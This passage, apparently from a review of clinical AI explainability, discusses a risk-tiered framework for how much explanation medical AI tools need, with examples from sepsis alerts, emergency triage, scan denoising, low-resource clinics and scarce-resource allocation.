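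This avoids spending effort on explanations that nobody needs, and it agrees with what intensive-care clinicians in Toronto said about their lack of time. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* offers some further support, because clinicians in that study rated explainability as less important in an emergency triage scenario than in two others, although they still rated it highly.

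It is not always clear which tier a system belongs in. A sepsis alert only supports a clinician's decision, which suggests the middle tier, but a missed case can kill, which suggests the highest. Raghupathi chooses the middle tier. Ibrahim and Hudson, who also want requirements to rise with risk, put emergency triage in the highest. Storing the reasons for the software's output would resolve part of the disagreement, since both proposals call for cases to be open to later analysis. They still differ on what a nurse should see while the patient is waiting.

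Some tasks in the lowest tier can also affect a diagnosis. Software that removes noise from a scan might remove a small tumour as well, before any radiologist sees the image.

It also matters whether the doctor can check the result another way. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanations matter more in poorer countries, where doctors often lack confirmatory tests and specialist colleagues. If so, the same product could need a fuller explanation in a rural clinic than in a university hospital, even when the task and urgency are the same.

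Decisions about scarce resources raise a question of fairness, separate from those of risk and urgency. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines. They would choose an interpretable model for this, even if it were somewhat less accurate, so that everyone knows the rules in advance. The English jurors faced a similar choice about kidney transplants, and 33 of the 36 voted for the most accurate system, which gave no explanation.

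Raghupathi acknowledges that the framework still needs testing in large studies and randomized trials. The framework requires the fullest explanations where the stakes are highest, but Raghupathi finds that saliency maps, LIME and SHAP all fall short of what clinicians need. Raghupathi advises organizations to admit when a full explanation is not feasible and to accept a trade-off with performance "in some contexts", but does not specify which, so a hospital with an accurate cancer model and no reliable way to explain it would still have to decide for itself whether to use it.
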